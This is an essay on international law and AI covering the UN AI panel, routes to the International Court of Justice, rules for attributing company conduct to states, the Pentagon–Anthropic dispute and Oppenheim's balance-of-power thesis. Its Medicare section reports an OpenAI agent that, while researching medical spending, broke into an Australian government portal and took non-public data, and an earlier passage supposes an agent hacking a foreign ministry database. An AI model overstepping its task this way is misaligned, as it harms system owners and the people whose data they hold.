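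The American delegate objected to the General Assembly's artificial intelligence panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The panel has no power over any government, so it is hard to see how it threatens American sovereignty. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted the vote and asked that developing countries be fairly included in AI governance. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

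The United States could not stop the appointments, and the panel published its first findings in July. More than 70 members did not vote, so the result was less overwhelming than the ratio suggests.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva the same month, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. It is a forum for discussion and cannot adopt binding rules. Shortly afterwards, António Guterres said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Global Issues reported. Small states can use the Dialogue to address the AI powers, but they cannot compel a response.

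Developing states asked for a greater say in AI governance at the UN's September meetings. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that these states should not merely receive standards they had too little part in writing. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic attended the same session. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI that month, up from five delegations four years earlier. President Trump dismissed concern about AI's risks as a "hoax". Developing states have enough votes to keep AI on the UN's agenda permanently, but they have no more power than they had in 1974 to make the technology's owners share it.

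### Which AI disputes could reach a court?

A weak state has no general way to sue the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, because neither accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. If an American or Chinese agency poisoned the training data of a Tuvaluan government model, Tuvalu would have a plausible complaint but nowhere to bring it. It could not sue Britain over a similar operation either, because Britain's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with other Commonwealth members, including Tuvalu.

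Some richer states have a better chance. The Netherlands and Japan each have a 1950s friendship treaty with the United States that, like the one Nicaragua used, gives the court jurisdiction. If the United States broke its promises about trade or fair treatment by denying their companies AI services, either government could bring a case. The United States would probably rely on the treaties' exceptions for essential security interests, but in Nicaragua's case the judges held that they could review such a claim and did not have to take a government's word for it. The United States could end either treaty, as it did with Iran, but this would not stop a case already under way.

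Disputes over export controls can also go to the World Trade Organization, whose members accept its dispute procedure when they join. But its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 for lack of adjudicators. If a small country won a case about AI chips, the losing government could appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

A state cannot sue an AI company at the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties. A claim about a company's model would have to identify something the company's home government did wrong, such as directing the company or failing to regulate it.

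An advisory opinion is the most realistic route for most states. The Assembly could ask whether threatening to cut off another country's AI services can amount to unlawful intervention, or what a state must do to prevent AI developed on its territory from harming others. The second question looks more promising because the climate opinion rests partly on an old customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states' environment, and the judges might apply similar reasoning to AI. The first question could produce a vague answer, or one that favoured the AI powers, because states disagree so much about coercion.

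The UN General Assembly took this risk when it asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. In 1996 the judges split 7–7, and on the president's casting vote they declined to say whether a state could lawfully use such weapons when its survival was at stake. Nuclear-armed states and opponents of nuclear weapons have both cited the opinion ever since.

### Are such victories only symbolic?

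El Salvador's delegate told the UN General Assembly in 1986 that Nicaragua had gone to court for a propaganda victory. The case did little to turn American voters against President Reagan, who won re-election in a landslide seven months after Nicaragua filed it. His ambassador to the UN, Jeane Kirkpatrick, dismissed the court as a "semi-legal, semi-judicial, semi-political body". If a great power can ignore a judgment with so little consequence, suing it may seem a poor use of a small government's money.

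British ministers supplied some of the best evidence against this view in 2025, when they defended the Chagos treaty by warning that further rulings in favour of Mauritius could make the base on Diego Garcia inoperable. They had political reasons to exaggerate the danger, but they evidently regarded a non-binding opinion as a serious problem. Australia also settled with Nauru before any ruling on the merits.

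Nicaragua used lawsuits against its neighbours in much the same way. In July 1986 it sued Costa Rica and Honduras for sheltering the Contras. It dropped the case against Costa Rica after a regional peace agreement in August 1987, but kept the one against Honduras, where it faced a greater military threat, until 1992. Pellet openly describes the lawsuits as a means of pressure. He was on Nicaragua's side, but the timing of the cases supports his account.

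These examples involve middling or small powers with reasons to settle. Britain wanted secure legal title to a base, and Australia wanted good relations in the Pacific. The United States had fewer reasons to settle in 1986, and it has since been able to delay the Chagos treaty without being a party to it.

A legal victory over an AI power would probably be most useful to a state that could already withhold something the AI power needs. The Dutch government, for example, could cite a favourable court opinion to justify restricting sales of lithography machines, and other governments would find it harder to call the restrictions a breach of faith. Tuvalu, which has no such leverage, would have to persuade states like the Netherlands to act on its behalf.

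## Private firms with state-scale AI power

Sovereign equality governs relations between states, but private companies build most frontier AI and largely decide who may use it. OpenAI has no vote at the United Nations, and it owes almost no duties under international law because human rights treaties, the ban on force and the rule against intervention bind states. Companies answer mainly to the domestic law of the places where they operate.

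Some treaties do impose duties on companies, such as those that make shipowners liable for oil spills. But companies have gained international rights faster than duties. Many investment treaties let companies take governments to arbitration but give governments no equivalent claim. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that the General Assembly's first resolution on AI merely "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws".

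### The East India Company

Companies with the powers of a state are much older than AI. In 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, the East India Company, a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1661, Charles II allowed the company to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. It later took control of Bengal by force, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there, from roughly 20 million people. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

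In Britain the East India Company was a business that Parliament could regulate, but in India it made treaties and fought wars as a ruler. The Nawab of the Carnatic, an Indian prince, sued it in London over revenues he said it owed him. In 1793 the Court of Chancery dismissed his case because the two had dealt with each other as independent states would.

Foreign governments sometimes held a state responsible for the acts of its companies. In 1623 agents of the Dutch East India Company tortured and executed ten Englishmen on the island of Ambon. England pursued the matter with the Dutch Republic, which promised in a 1654 peace treaty to see the culprits punished. Arbitrators awarded the English East India Company £85,000. In the Island of Palmas case of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber treated the Dutch company's acts of colonisation as acts of the Netherlands itself, because the Dutch state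 had given the company public powers.

Chesterman thinks today's technology companies rival the position of the English East India Company in the early nineteenth century. He accepts that they lack its economic and military power, but considers their cultural and political influence arguably greater. He writes that the company had its own army and controlled half of global trade. The trade figure is often repeated but hard to believe, since the company's cargoes were well under half even of Britain's own imports.

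The comparison with the East India Company fails in several ways. No AI company governs territory, taxes a population or commands an army, and most of an AI company's customers can change suppliers. Its home government can also act much faster. A letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, so the East India Company's officers could start a war before anyone at home could forbid it. The American export order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models out of use almost at once.

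AI companies also have no charter. This makes them less dangerous than the East India Company, but it removes the link between company and state that Huber relied on. A government that never gave a company public powers can more easily deny responsibility for what the company does.

### When a company's acts count as a state's

The modern rules of attribution are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts regard much of their content as customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its obligations and counts as its own. A company's conduct doesn't normally count, even if the company is based in the state or belongs to it. There are four main routes to attribution:

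- **State organs (Article 4).** The acts of ministries, armies, courts and local authorities are acts of the state. This route would cover a government laboratory but not OpenAI.
- **Delegated authority (Article 5).** A state answers for a private body that the law empowers to do a government's work, such as a company that runs a prison. The chartered companies would fit here.
- **Instructions or control (Article 8).** A state answers for private people who act on its instructions, or under its direction or control. Under the Nicaragua judgment, this means control of the particular operation.
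- **Later adoption (Article 11).** A state can make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. Iran's leaders approved and decided to keep the hostages, and the International Court of Justice held in 1980 that the continuing occupation had become an act of the Iranian state.

Whether a company exercises delegated state authority or merely follows state instructions matters when its AI agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions) does more than anyone asked. The acts of a body with delegated authority count as the state's even when it exceeds its orders, as long as it is acting in its official capacity. A contractor's acts generally do not count as the state's if it clearly goes beyond its instructions. Suppose an American agency hired a company to study foreign health spending,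 and the company's AI agent broke into a foreign ministry's database. The agency could reply that it had ordered only a report, and that defense might succeed unless the agency controlled the operation.

### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to stop private conduct. In the leading case, Corfu Channel, Britain brought a claim against Albania after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing and Albania had failed to warn the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, but that controlling a territory does not in itself prove knowledge of everything that happens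 there.

The legal standard of care, due diligence, requires a government to make reasonable efforts, so it is not at fault merely because harm occurred. How much it must do depends on the risk and on its means. A rich state with many AI laboratories would have to do more than a poor one with none.

The court in Corfu Channel never established who laid the mines, but the Trail Smelter arbitration concerned a known private company. Fumes from its smelter in British Columbia damaged farms across the border in Washington state. Canada had agreed to arbitrate and paid compensation, although it did not own the smelter. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may allow such damage when it is serious and shown by clear and convincing evidence.

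Governments disagree about whether this duty applies to computer networks. A UN group of experts that included Americans has endorsed a version of it as a voluntary norm, while several European governments regard it as binding. Australia has stated publicly that a state should take reasonable steps to end harmful cyber activity from its territory if it knows of the activity and can stop it.

### The Medicare breach

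Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then made the Medicare server carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data.

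OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

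None of the four grounds for attribution makes the United States responsible for the breach. OpenAI is not an American state organ, and nothing published suggests that it was exercising governmental authority or that an American official directed the agent. The United States has not adopted the breach as its own either, though it might have come closer to doing so if it had endorsed the operation and kept the data for its own use.

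Australia has a better but still weak argument under the duty of care. No public evidence shows that the American government knew about the agent in June, when even OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach, so Australia would have to argue that the United States should have regulated such agents before one caused harm. The climate opinion of 2025 gives this some support, since it treats regulating private companies as part of a state's duty to prevent harm. But the Medicare breach would probably fall short of the Trail Smelter standard of serious harm. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

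A second breach would be harder to excuse. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the first one in a speech at the UN, so the United States can no longer say it was unaware of the danger. But knowing that an agent might break into a foreign system is less specific than knowing that there are mines in a channel.

If Australia could prove a breach of duty, it could ask the United States to stop any continuing violation, promise to prevent a repetition and pay for the damage, mostly the cost of the investigation. It could not take the claim to the International Court of Justice without American consent. In practice, it can protest and ask the US government to regulate.

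Australia has more options against OpenAI itself, which it could sue or prosecute in Australian courts because the company has no state immunity. If an American intelligence agency had run the same agent, the agent's conduct would be attributable to the United States. Australia would then have a much stronger claim under international law, but immunity would probably keep the case out of Australian courts.

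A prosecution would also be difficult because the basic Australian hacking offence requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did. Albanese gave no direct answer in November when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A government review has suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government also plans an AI regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly.

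These reforms are probably more useful to Australia than a claim against the United States. They are an ordinary use of sovereignty, and Tuvalu could legally adopt them too. But a fine matters only if the company has assets or customers that the state can reach, and OpenAI could leave Tuvalu at almost no cost. Even Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it.

### Are technology companies becoming rivals to states?

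Chesterman suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. He thinks AI is shifting economic power, and increasingly political power, away from governments. He raises the possibility that states are losing their position as the world's main political actors.

Much of Chesterman's evidence concerns money and expertise. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. By 2022 industry was responsible for all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's index. Governments therefore depend on companies for much of what they know about the technology, and Chesterman describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" in applying existing laws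 to these companies.

He also points to the influence of Elon Musk, who controls rockets, satellite internet and a social network. Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, a kind of decision that few private citizens have ever made in a foreign war.

Chesterman's own account of China weakens the argument that companies are displacing states. Between 2020 and 2023 the Chinese government disciplined its largest technology companies, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value, and Alibaba announced that it would split into six units, though it later dropped several of the planned spin-offs. Beijing accepted these losses, but Chesterman doubts that Washington or Brussels would. This suggests that Western governments lack the will to control their companies more than they lack the power.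 But if a government never uses a power because its companies have made it too expensive to use, it has lost some of that power in practice.

Comparisons of a company's size with a country's GDP are much weaker evidence. GDP measures a year's output, while market value is the price investors put on all of a company's expected future profits. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, more than Japan produces in a year, but its revenue in the financial year to January 2025 was about $130 billion, less than Slovakia's GDP.

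Revenue is a poor match for GDP too, because it includes the cost of things a company buys from others. A shop that buys a computer for $900 and sells it for $1,000 has $1,000 in revenue but adds only $100 to GDP. Comparing revenue with GDP makes companies look much larger relative to countries than they are.

Even a correct economic comparison between firms and states would be a poor measure of sovereign power. Nauru has a tiny economy but can imprison people, license fishing fleets and vote at the UN, none of which Nvidia can do. The East India Company was ruling Bengal when it nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and had to borrow £1.4 million from the British government. Its power came from soldiers and taxes, which its share price did not measure. More useful tests of an AI company's power are how quickly its customers could replace it and whether it can refuse an order from its own government.

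### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tested the second of these in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

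Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The restrictions also covered other contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

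Anthropic went to court twice because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had ample support for its view of the security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). Morse thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

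A second view is that AI companies extend their home state's power because that state can compel them. The dispute supports this only in part. The government could punish Anthropic severely for refusing, and the company could seek relief only in American courts. But Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost a customer. It is easier for the government to order a company to stop providing a service, as it did with the export order to Anthropic in June, than to force it to provide one on terms it rejects. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to give priority to defence contracts, but it is unclear whether this power extends to rewriting the limits on what a model may do.

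Anthropic's resistance offers other states little reassurance. Its condition on surveillance protected Americans, and the dispute was about what the American government could do with an American product. Foreign governments had no part in the negotiations and no standing to demand similar protection for their own citizens.

The second view still seems closer to the truth for the leading AI companies. Their staff, headquarters and much of their computing capacity are within reach of one government, which can also stop their exports. They are freest where that government has little interest in what they do. The Medicare breach may be an example, since nothing suggests that Washington was involved. For a weak state, this is worse than if either view were entirely right, because the home government can direct a company when it wants to, and the rules of attribution let it disclaim the company's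 conduct the rest of the time.

### Companies that sign beside governments

On 9 November 2026, companies and governments signed the same declaration on AI safety, the Paris Call. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six governments, four civil society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The next day's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

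A company does not become a government's legal equal by signing a document alongside it. In 1952 the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's argument that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between Iran and Britain. The court called the concession a contract between a government and a foreign company. States can give companies some international standing. In the Texaco case, the arbitrator held that Libya's contracts gave the oil companies a limited capacity to invoke international law. But those contracts contained enforceable promises and an arbitration clause, and the Paris Call has neither.

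The text also treats governments and developers differently. Governments recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when it crosses borders. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models within their control. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. A company that accepts these terms is agreeing to be regulated rather than claiming sovereignty.

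The promises may have more effect in domestic law. Australian law, for instance, prohibits misleading conduct in trade, so a company that advertised its commitments under the Call and then ignored them might face a claim there. Of the three involved in the Medicare breach, only OpenAI had signed the Call by 10 November. Australia and the United States had not.

The mixed list could also affect equality of influence over the declaration's text. About 50 people joined the discussions in Paris, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so most of the UN's 193 members cannot have taken part. A small state that was absent can still sign, but it would be accepting a text that foreign companies had more opportunity to influence. At the General Assembly, only the state would have had a vote.

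## Does international law need a balance of power?

The remedies that international law gives a weak state work best when someone can impose consequences on a stronger state that ignores them. Oppenheim made a similar claim about international law as a whole. In the first edition of his textbook, in 1905, he claimed that a law of nations can exist only if there is a balance of power between its members, meaning that no state is strong enough to overrule all the others. In the 1912 edition, this is the first of six "morals" that he drew from the history of the subject. He reasoned that if states cannot keep one another in check, one that grows too strong will tend to do as it likes and ignore the rules. He thought the times of Louis XIV and Napoleon had shown this clearly.

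If he was right, Tuvalu's legal equality with the United States depends more on China and Russia balancing American power than on the UN Charter.

### Oppenheim's argument

The claim rests on four premises:

1. No authority stands above sovereign states to enforce the rules between them.
2. The rules therefore have force only if states can enforce them on one another.
3. Other states cannot enforce the rules on a state that has become too powerful.
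4. A state that nobody can check will do as it likes.

The second premise covers intervention by other states as well as retaliation by the victim. Oppenheim thought that if a state broke a universally recognised rule, for example by claiming jurisdiction over foreign merchant ships on the high seas, every other state had a right to intervene and make it submit. A state would therefore be over-powerful only if it were stronger than a coalition.

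Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the law cannot restrain the strongest state, not that the rules lose their force among the others. Two weak neighbours can still hold each other to a border treaty, and the strongest state may even help them do it. Oppenheim needed a further premise, perhaps that rules which one member can ignore at will are not the law of the whole community. That is doubtful as a claim about law but reasonable as one about equality. Rules that bind every state except one may still be law, but they no longer apply equally to all states.

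### Three claims about balance

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims. The first is that the balance of power is a rule of law, so states must preserve it or may act against a state that upsets it. The second, Oppenheim's, is that law cannot exist without balance. The third and most modest is that balance makes law work better. *The Balance of Power in International Law* (Vagts and Vagts, 1979) traces the first two from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to the First World War. Many jurists of that period accepted one or the other, though some always dissented. Most modern lawyers would doubt that balance has much to do with law.

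The best evidence for a legal rule on the balance of power is the Peace of Utrecht of 1713, which ended most of the War of the Spanish Succession. A grandson of Louis XIV had inherited Spain and its empire, and other governments feared that one king might eventually rule both France and Spain. Under the settlement he kept Spain but renounced his claim to France, while French princes renounced theirs to Spain. The renunciations referred to the balance or equilibrium of power, and so did the treaty between Britain and Spain. Some lawyers read this as recognition of a general rule. One of them, the Frenchman Léonce Donnadieu, still argued in 1900 that the balance of power was a legal principle.

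A narrower reading seems better. France and Spain made specific promises to keep their crowns apart in order to preserve the balance of power. A reason given in one treaty does not create a duty for states that never signed it. The American jurist Henry Wheaton thought such questions belonged "rather to the science of politics than of public law". British governments later took a similar view, denying that a change in the balance of power could release a state from its treaty obligations.

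Oppenheim also called the balance of power a principle of policy and not of law. But he thought international law excused an intervention to preserve the balance, even one that violated the target's independence. A principle that can excuse a violation has some legal effect. The UN Charter's ban on force has since removed this excuse, so a state cannot lawfully attack a rival for growing too strong.

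The claim that balance is a legal rule is also hard to reconcile with the claim that law depends on balance. A state that destroyed the balance would be breaking a legal rule, but if law cannot exist without balance, that rule would no longer exist once the balance was gone.

Oppenheim's textbook stated that international law could not exist without a balance of power. Vagts and Vagts note that later editors dropped this statement. A single period in which law worked without a balance would refute it, but not the more modest claim that powerful states obey the law more often when others can penalize disobedience, which needs different evidence.

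### Why Oppenheim wanted a balance

Oppenheim's first lesson was about politics, which is odd for a legal positivist. He held that international law consists of the rules states have made through treaties and custom, and he tried to keep morality and politics out of it. Earlier writers such as Grotius had believed in a natural law that human reason could discover and that would bind even a state nobody could stop. Oppenheim rejected natural law and defined law as rules that a community agrees someone should enforce, so he had little basis for saying that international law would still bind states if enforcement became impossible.

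Kingsbury (2002), in *Legal Positivism as Normative Politics*, argues that Oppenheim's positivism was a moral and political choice. On this reading, Oppenheim thought that clear rules, separate from moral argument, were the best way to promote peace, order and legal control of violence. According to the summary of a 2004 version of the paper, he also wanted his readers to help create the conditions for such law: a society of states, a balance of power and a commitment to positivism. Kingsbury admits that it is speculative how far Oppenheim consciously held this view.

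If Kingsbury is right, Oppenheim was partly urging governments to maintain a balance, which would make his thin evidence easier to forgive. He relied on the examples of two French rulers, but European states went on signing treaties and exchanging ambassadors while each was in power.

### When does obeying pay?

A simple calculation shows what the premise about enforcement requires. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a government can gain an amount g, once, by breaking a rule, and that other states then respond in ways that cost it c in every later year. The government cares less about costs that are further away, so it multiplies each cost by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, for every year it has to wait. The total cost of breaking the rule is:

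cd + cd² + cd³ + … = c × d/(1 − d)

Obeying pays if g is no greater than this total.

Let g be 10 and d be 0.8, so that d/(1 − d) is 4. If other states can impose a loss of 3 a year, the total is 12, which is more than 10, so the government does better to obey. If they can impose a loss of only 1 a year, the total is 4, and it does better to break the rule. The turning point is a loss of 2.5 a year. In these terms, a state is over-powerful if the others cannot impose a loss that high on it.

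Weaker states acting together can also take the place of a rival of similar strength. Thirty small states that each impose a penalty of 0.1 have the same effect as one great power that imposes 3, provided that all thirty act. Patience also helps. If d rises to 0.92, a penalty of only 1 a year adds up to 11.5, and obeying is again the better choice.

The model leaves out a good deal. States may not notice a breach or may blame the wrong government, punishing a great power harms the states that do it, and a strong state can sometimes change a rule instead of breaking it. The model also assumes that the breach does not alter any state's strength, but a state that conquers its neighbour may be harder to punish afterwards.

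Oppenheim's argument also treats obedience purely as a calculation. Krisch (2004), in *Imperial International Law*, points out that governments follow some rules because breaking them has become unthinkable. His example was that no great power would still consider imposing direct colonial rule on a weaker people. President Trump's demands for Greenland make the example less secure than it was in 2004, but the general point still counts against Oppenheim's fourth premise.

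### The United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without a rival of similar strength, so the years that followed are the best modern test of Oppenheim's claim. In *Hegemonic International Law*, Detlev Vagts (2001), a historian of the balance of power, asked what international law would look like if it were adapted to the dominance of one state. He wrote that the United States could send its forces anywhere without much risk and spent more on them than all other states combined. The spending claim was an exaggeration, since the American share of world military spending was well under half, but no other state came close.

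Vagts expected a dominant state to set aside the rule against intervention and to avoid treaties that let weaker states combine against it. It would then declare the convenient parts of those treaties to be customary law. It could also stop a new custom from forming by not taking part. But it would still want some law, because trade needs rules and weaker states need to know what the dominant state expects of them.

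An American precedent was a 1903 treaty in which Cuba consented to American intervention to maintain an adequate government. The United States intervened in 1906, and Oppenheim classed this as intervention by right. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later defended the Nazi order in Europe, admired the treaty's vague wording because it let the stronger party decide what it meant.

American conduct after 1991 was more mixed than Vagts sketched or Oppenheim predicted. The United States used the law when it helped create the World Trade Organization. It tried to loosen the law on the use of force by bombing Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation and by invading Iraq in 2003. It stayed out of the International Criminal Court and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

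José Alvarez, an American international lawyer, argued in 2003 that a dominant state could also legislate through the Security Council. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council ordered every state to freeze terrorists' money and make financing terrorism a crime. A treaty would have bound only the states that consented to it. Tuvalu, which had joined the UN a year earlier, had to comply even though it had no vote on the Council.

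In *International Law in Times of Hegemony*, Krisch (2005) finds a similar pattern under Spanish, British and American dominance. The leading state uses international law, tries to make it more hierarchical, withdraws from parts that constrain it too much and puts its own domestic law in their place. Since 1986, for example, American law has required the president to judge each year whether the main drug-producing countries are cooperating enough, and those that are not can lose aid.

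Krisch argues that dominant states stop short of abandoning international law because it saves them trouble. Making one general rule takes less effort than bargaining separately with nearly two hundred governments, and weaker states obey a rule more willingly if they had some say in it or think it legitimate. A rule can also preserve the leading state's preferences after its power has declined. But weaker states will see the law as legitimate only if it sometimes goes against the leading state. A state that breaks the rules too often loses these benefits, so it has some reason to comply even when nobody can retaliate.

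The landmine treaty came into force in 1999 and the International Criminal Court opened in 2002, both without American approval. Vagts had predicted that a ban on executing people for crimes they committed as minors could not become customary law without the United States. The US Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005, mainly on constitutional grounds, though it cited international opinion as support.

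### Was American dominance complete?

Defenders of Oppenheim can reply that the United States was never strong enough for this to be a fair test. Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons. The European Union was an equal in trade. When the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, the threat of European retaliation against more than $2 billion of American goods helped persuade President George W. Bush to lift the tariffs. Vagts himself doubted that the United States was a full hegemon, because it lacked the political and psychological readiness to rule others.

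The reply is a good one, but it exposes an ambiguity in the original claim. Oppenheim wrote of an "over-powerful" state in one sentence and an "omnipotent" one in the next. If balance means only that no state is omnipotent, the world had a balance even in the 1990s. History can hardly test that version of the claim, because no state has yet been omnipotent, though a large enough lead in AI might conceivably make one so. If balance means rough equality among the strongest states, the world had none after 1991, yet international law survived.

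The steel case also suggests that the overall balance of power matters less than who can retaliate on a particular issue. In 1986, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower, the United States defied the International Court of Justice over Nicaragua, which had very little to withhold from it. In 2003, when it had no comparable rival, the United States gave way over steel to the Europeans, who could restrict access to their market.

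Another reply is that the law survived only because American dominance had not yet had time to undermine it. Krisch accepts that changes in power affect the law slowly, so a few decades of dominance may be too short a test. In 2026 the United States seized Venezuela's president and attacked Iran. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, recent American practice has moved beyond the pattern Krisch described, towards fuller withdrawal and deliberate disruption. Oppenheim might have said that he predicted this behaviour and that it simply came late. But American dominance was declining by then, and under his theory a relative decline should have made the United States more careful.

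In *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order*, Hakimi and Cogan (2025) come close to reversing Oppenheim's claim. They argue that the law of the past eighty years grew with American power and came to depend on it. The United States promoted treaties, defended dozens of allies and gave over $21 billion to 179 international bodies in 2022. It also broke rules, stayed out of treaties it had helped to write and shaped much of the law to suit itself. Hakimi and Cogan would prefer a more balanced world, but they expect the loss of American support to threaten some of the rules that small states value.

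Their evidence shows that a dominant state can sustain international law when it wants to, but not that law needs such a state. Oppenheim likewise didn't show that law needs a balance of power. Milanovic (2026), in *Dystopian International Law*, thinks the quality of law between states depends largely on politics within them. In his view, authoritarian governments would weaken human rights law and international courts but keep the rules on civil aviation, because their planes also cross borders. He thinks a partial collapse of this kind is more likely than a total one, which might come with a world war. Review of Democracy's *The Difficult Target* (2026) cautions against declaring international law dead because it fails to restrain states, since it has survived many such failures.

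### A modern defence from Moscow

Rein Müllerson, an Estonian international lawyer, restated Oppenheim's position in *Law, Power and the Power of Precedent in International Relations* (2017). He wrote it for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Moscow forum whose annual meetings President Vladimir Putin addresses. Müllerson compares a balance of power between states to the separation of powers within a state. He argues that power tends to concentrate and that, since no constitution divides it between states, only other powers can limit it. He thinks the United States tried in the 1990s to turn international law into a system with a single centre, until China, Russia and some regional powers began to push back.

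The comparison with a constitution is helpful, but a court that checks a government is supposed to apply the law, whereas a rival power has no such duty and may prefer to break the same rules itself. Russia, for example, had annexed Crimea from Ukraine three years before Müllerson wrote. He called this a "reunification" and discussed it mainly as a question of precedent, alongside Kosovo's independence from Serbia. The setting in which he published may help explain why he wrote so much about American excesses and so little about Russian ones, though it does not refute his argument.

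The Cold War also supports his argument less than he suggests. He argues that the two superpowers restrained each other's use of force, but admits that fear of nuclear destruction did more to keep the peace than law did. Each superpower still invaded small states in its own neighbourhood, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and the United States in Grenada in 1983.

Müllerson argues that a balance of power is not enough on its own. States must also accept it as legitimate and cooperate to maintain it, as the European great powers did after 1815. That arrangement gave those powers special privileges, and Müllerson concedes that sovereign equality may suffer. But he thinks small states would gain overall, because a state under pressure from one great power could turn to another for help.

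### Poland and the Ottoman Empire

Poland is the classic case against this hope. In 1772 Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria, and Prussia wanted to avoid a war between the two. The three powers each took a piece of Poland so that none of them gained too much on the others. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 all three divided what remained. Poland did not exist as a state again until 1918. Oppenheim thought a balance of power was essential to international law, but balancing had helped to destroy the Polish state. In 1912 he gave the Poles as an example of a nation that was no longer a subject of international law because it had lost its state.

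Other small states lost less. The Italian jurist Pasquale Fiore complained in the nineteenth century that balance-of-power politics hurt small countries, and cited the loss of Nice and Savoy to France in 1860. Vagts and Vagts record that his French translator added a note calling the complaint ungracious, since France had just helped to unify Italy.

The same policy helped preserve the Ottoman Empire. Britain and France fought Russia in the 1850s partly to stop it from dominating the empire, and Oppenheim thought most interventions to preserve the empire were meant to maintain the balance of power. The Ottomans were stronger than the Poles, but they also benefited because the great powers, unlike Poland's neighbours, could not agree on a partition. A balance of power therefore protects a weak state only while its stronger neighbours would rather keep one another from taking it than divide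 it among themselves.

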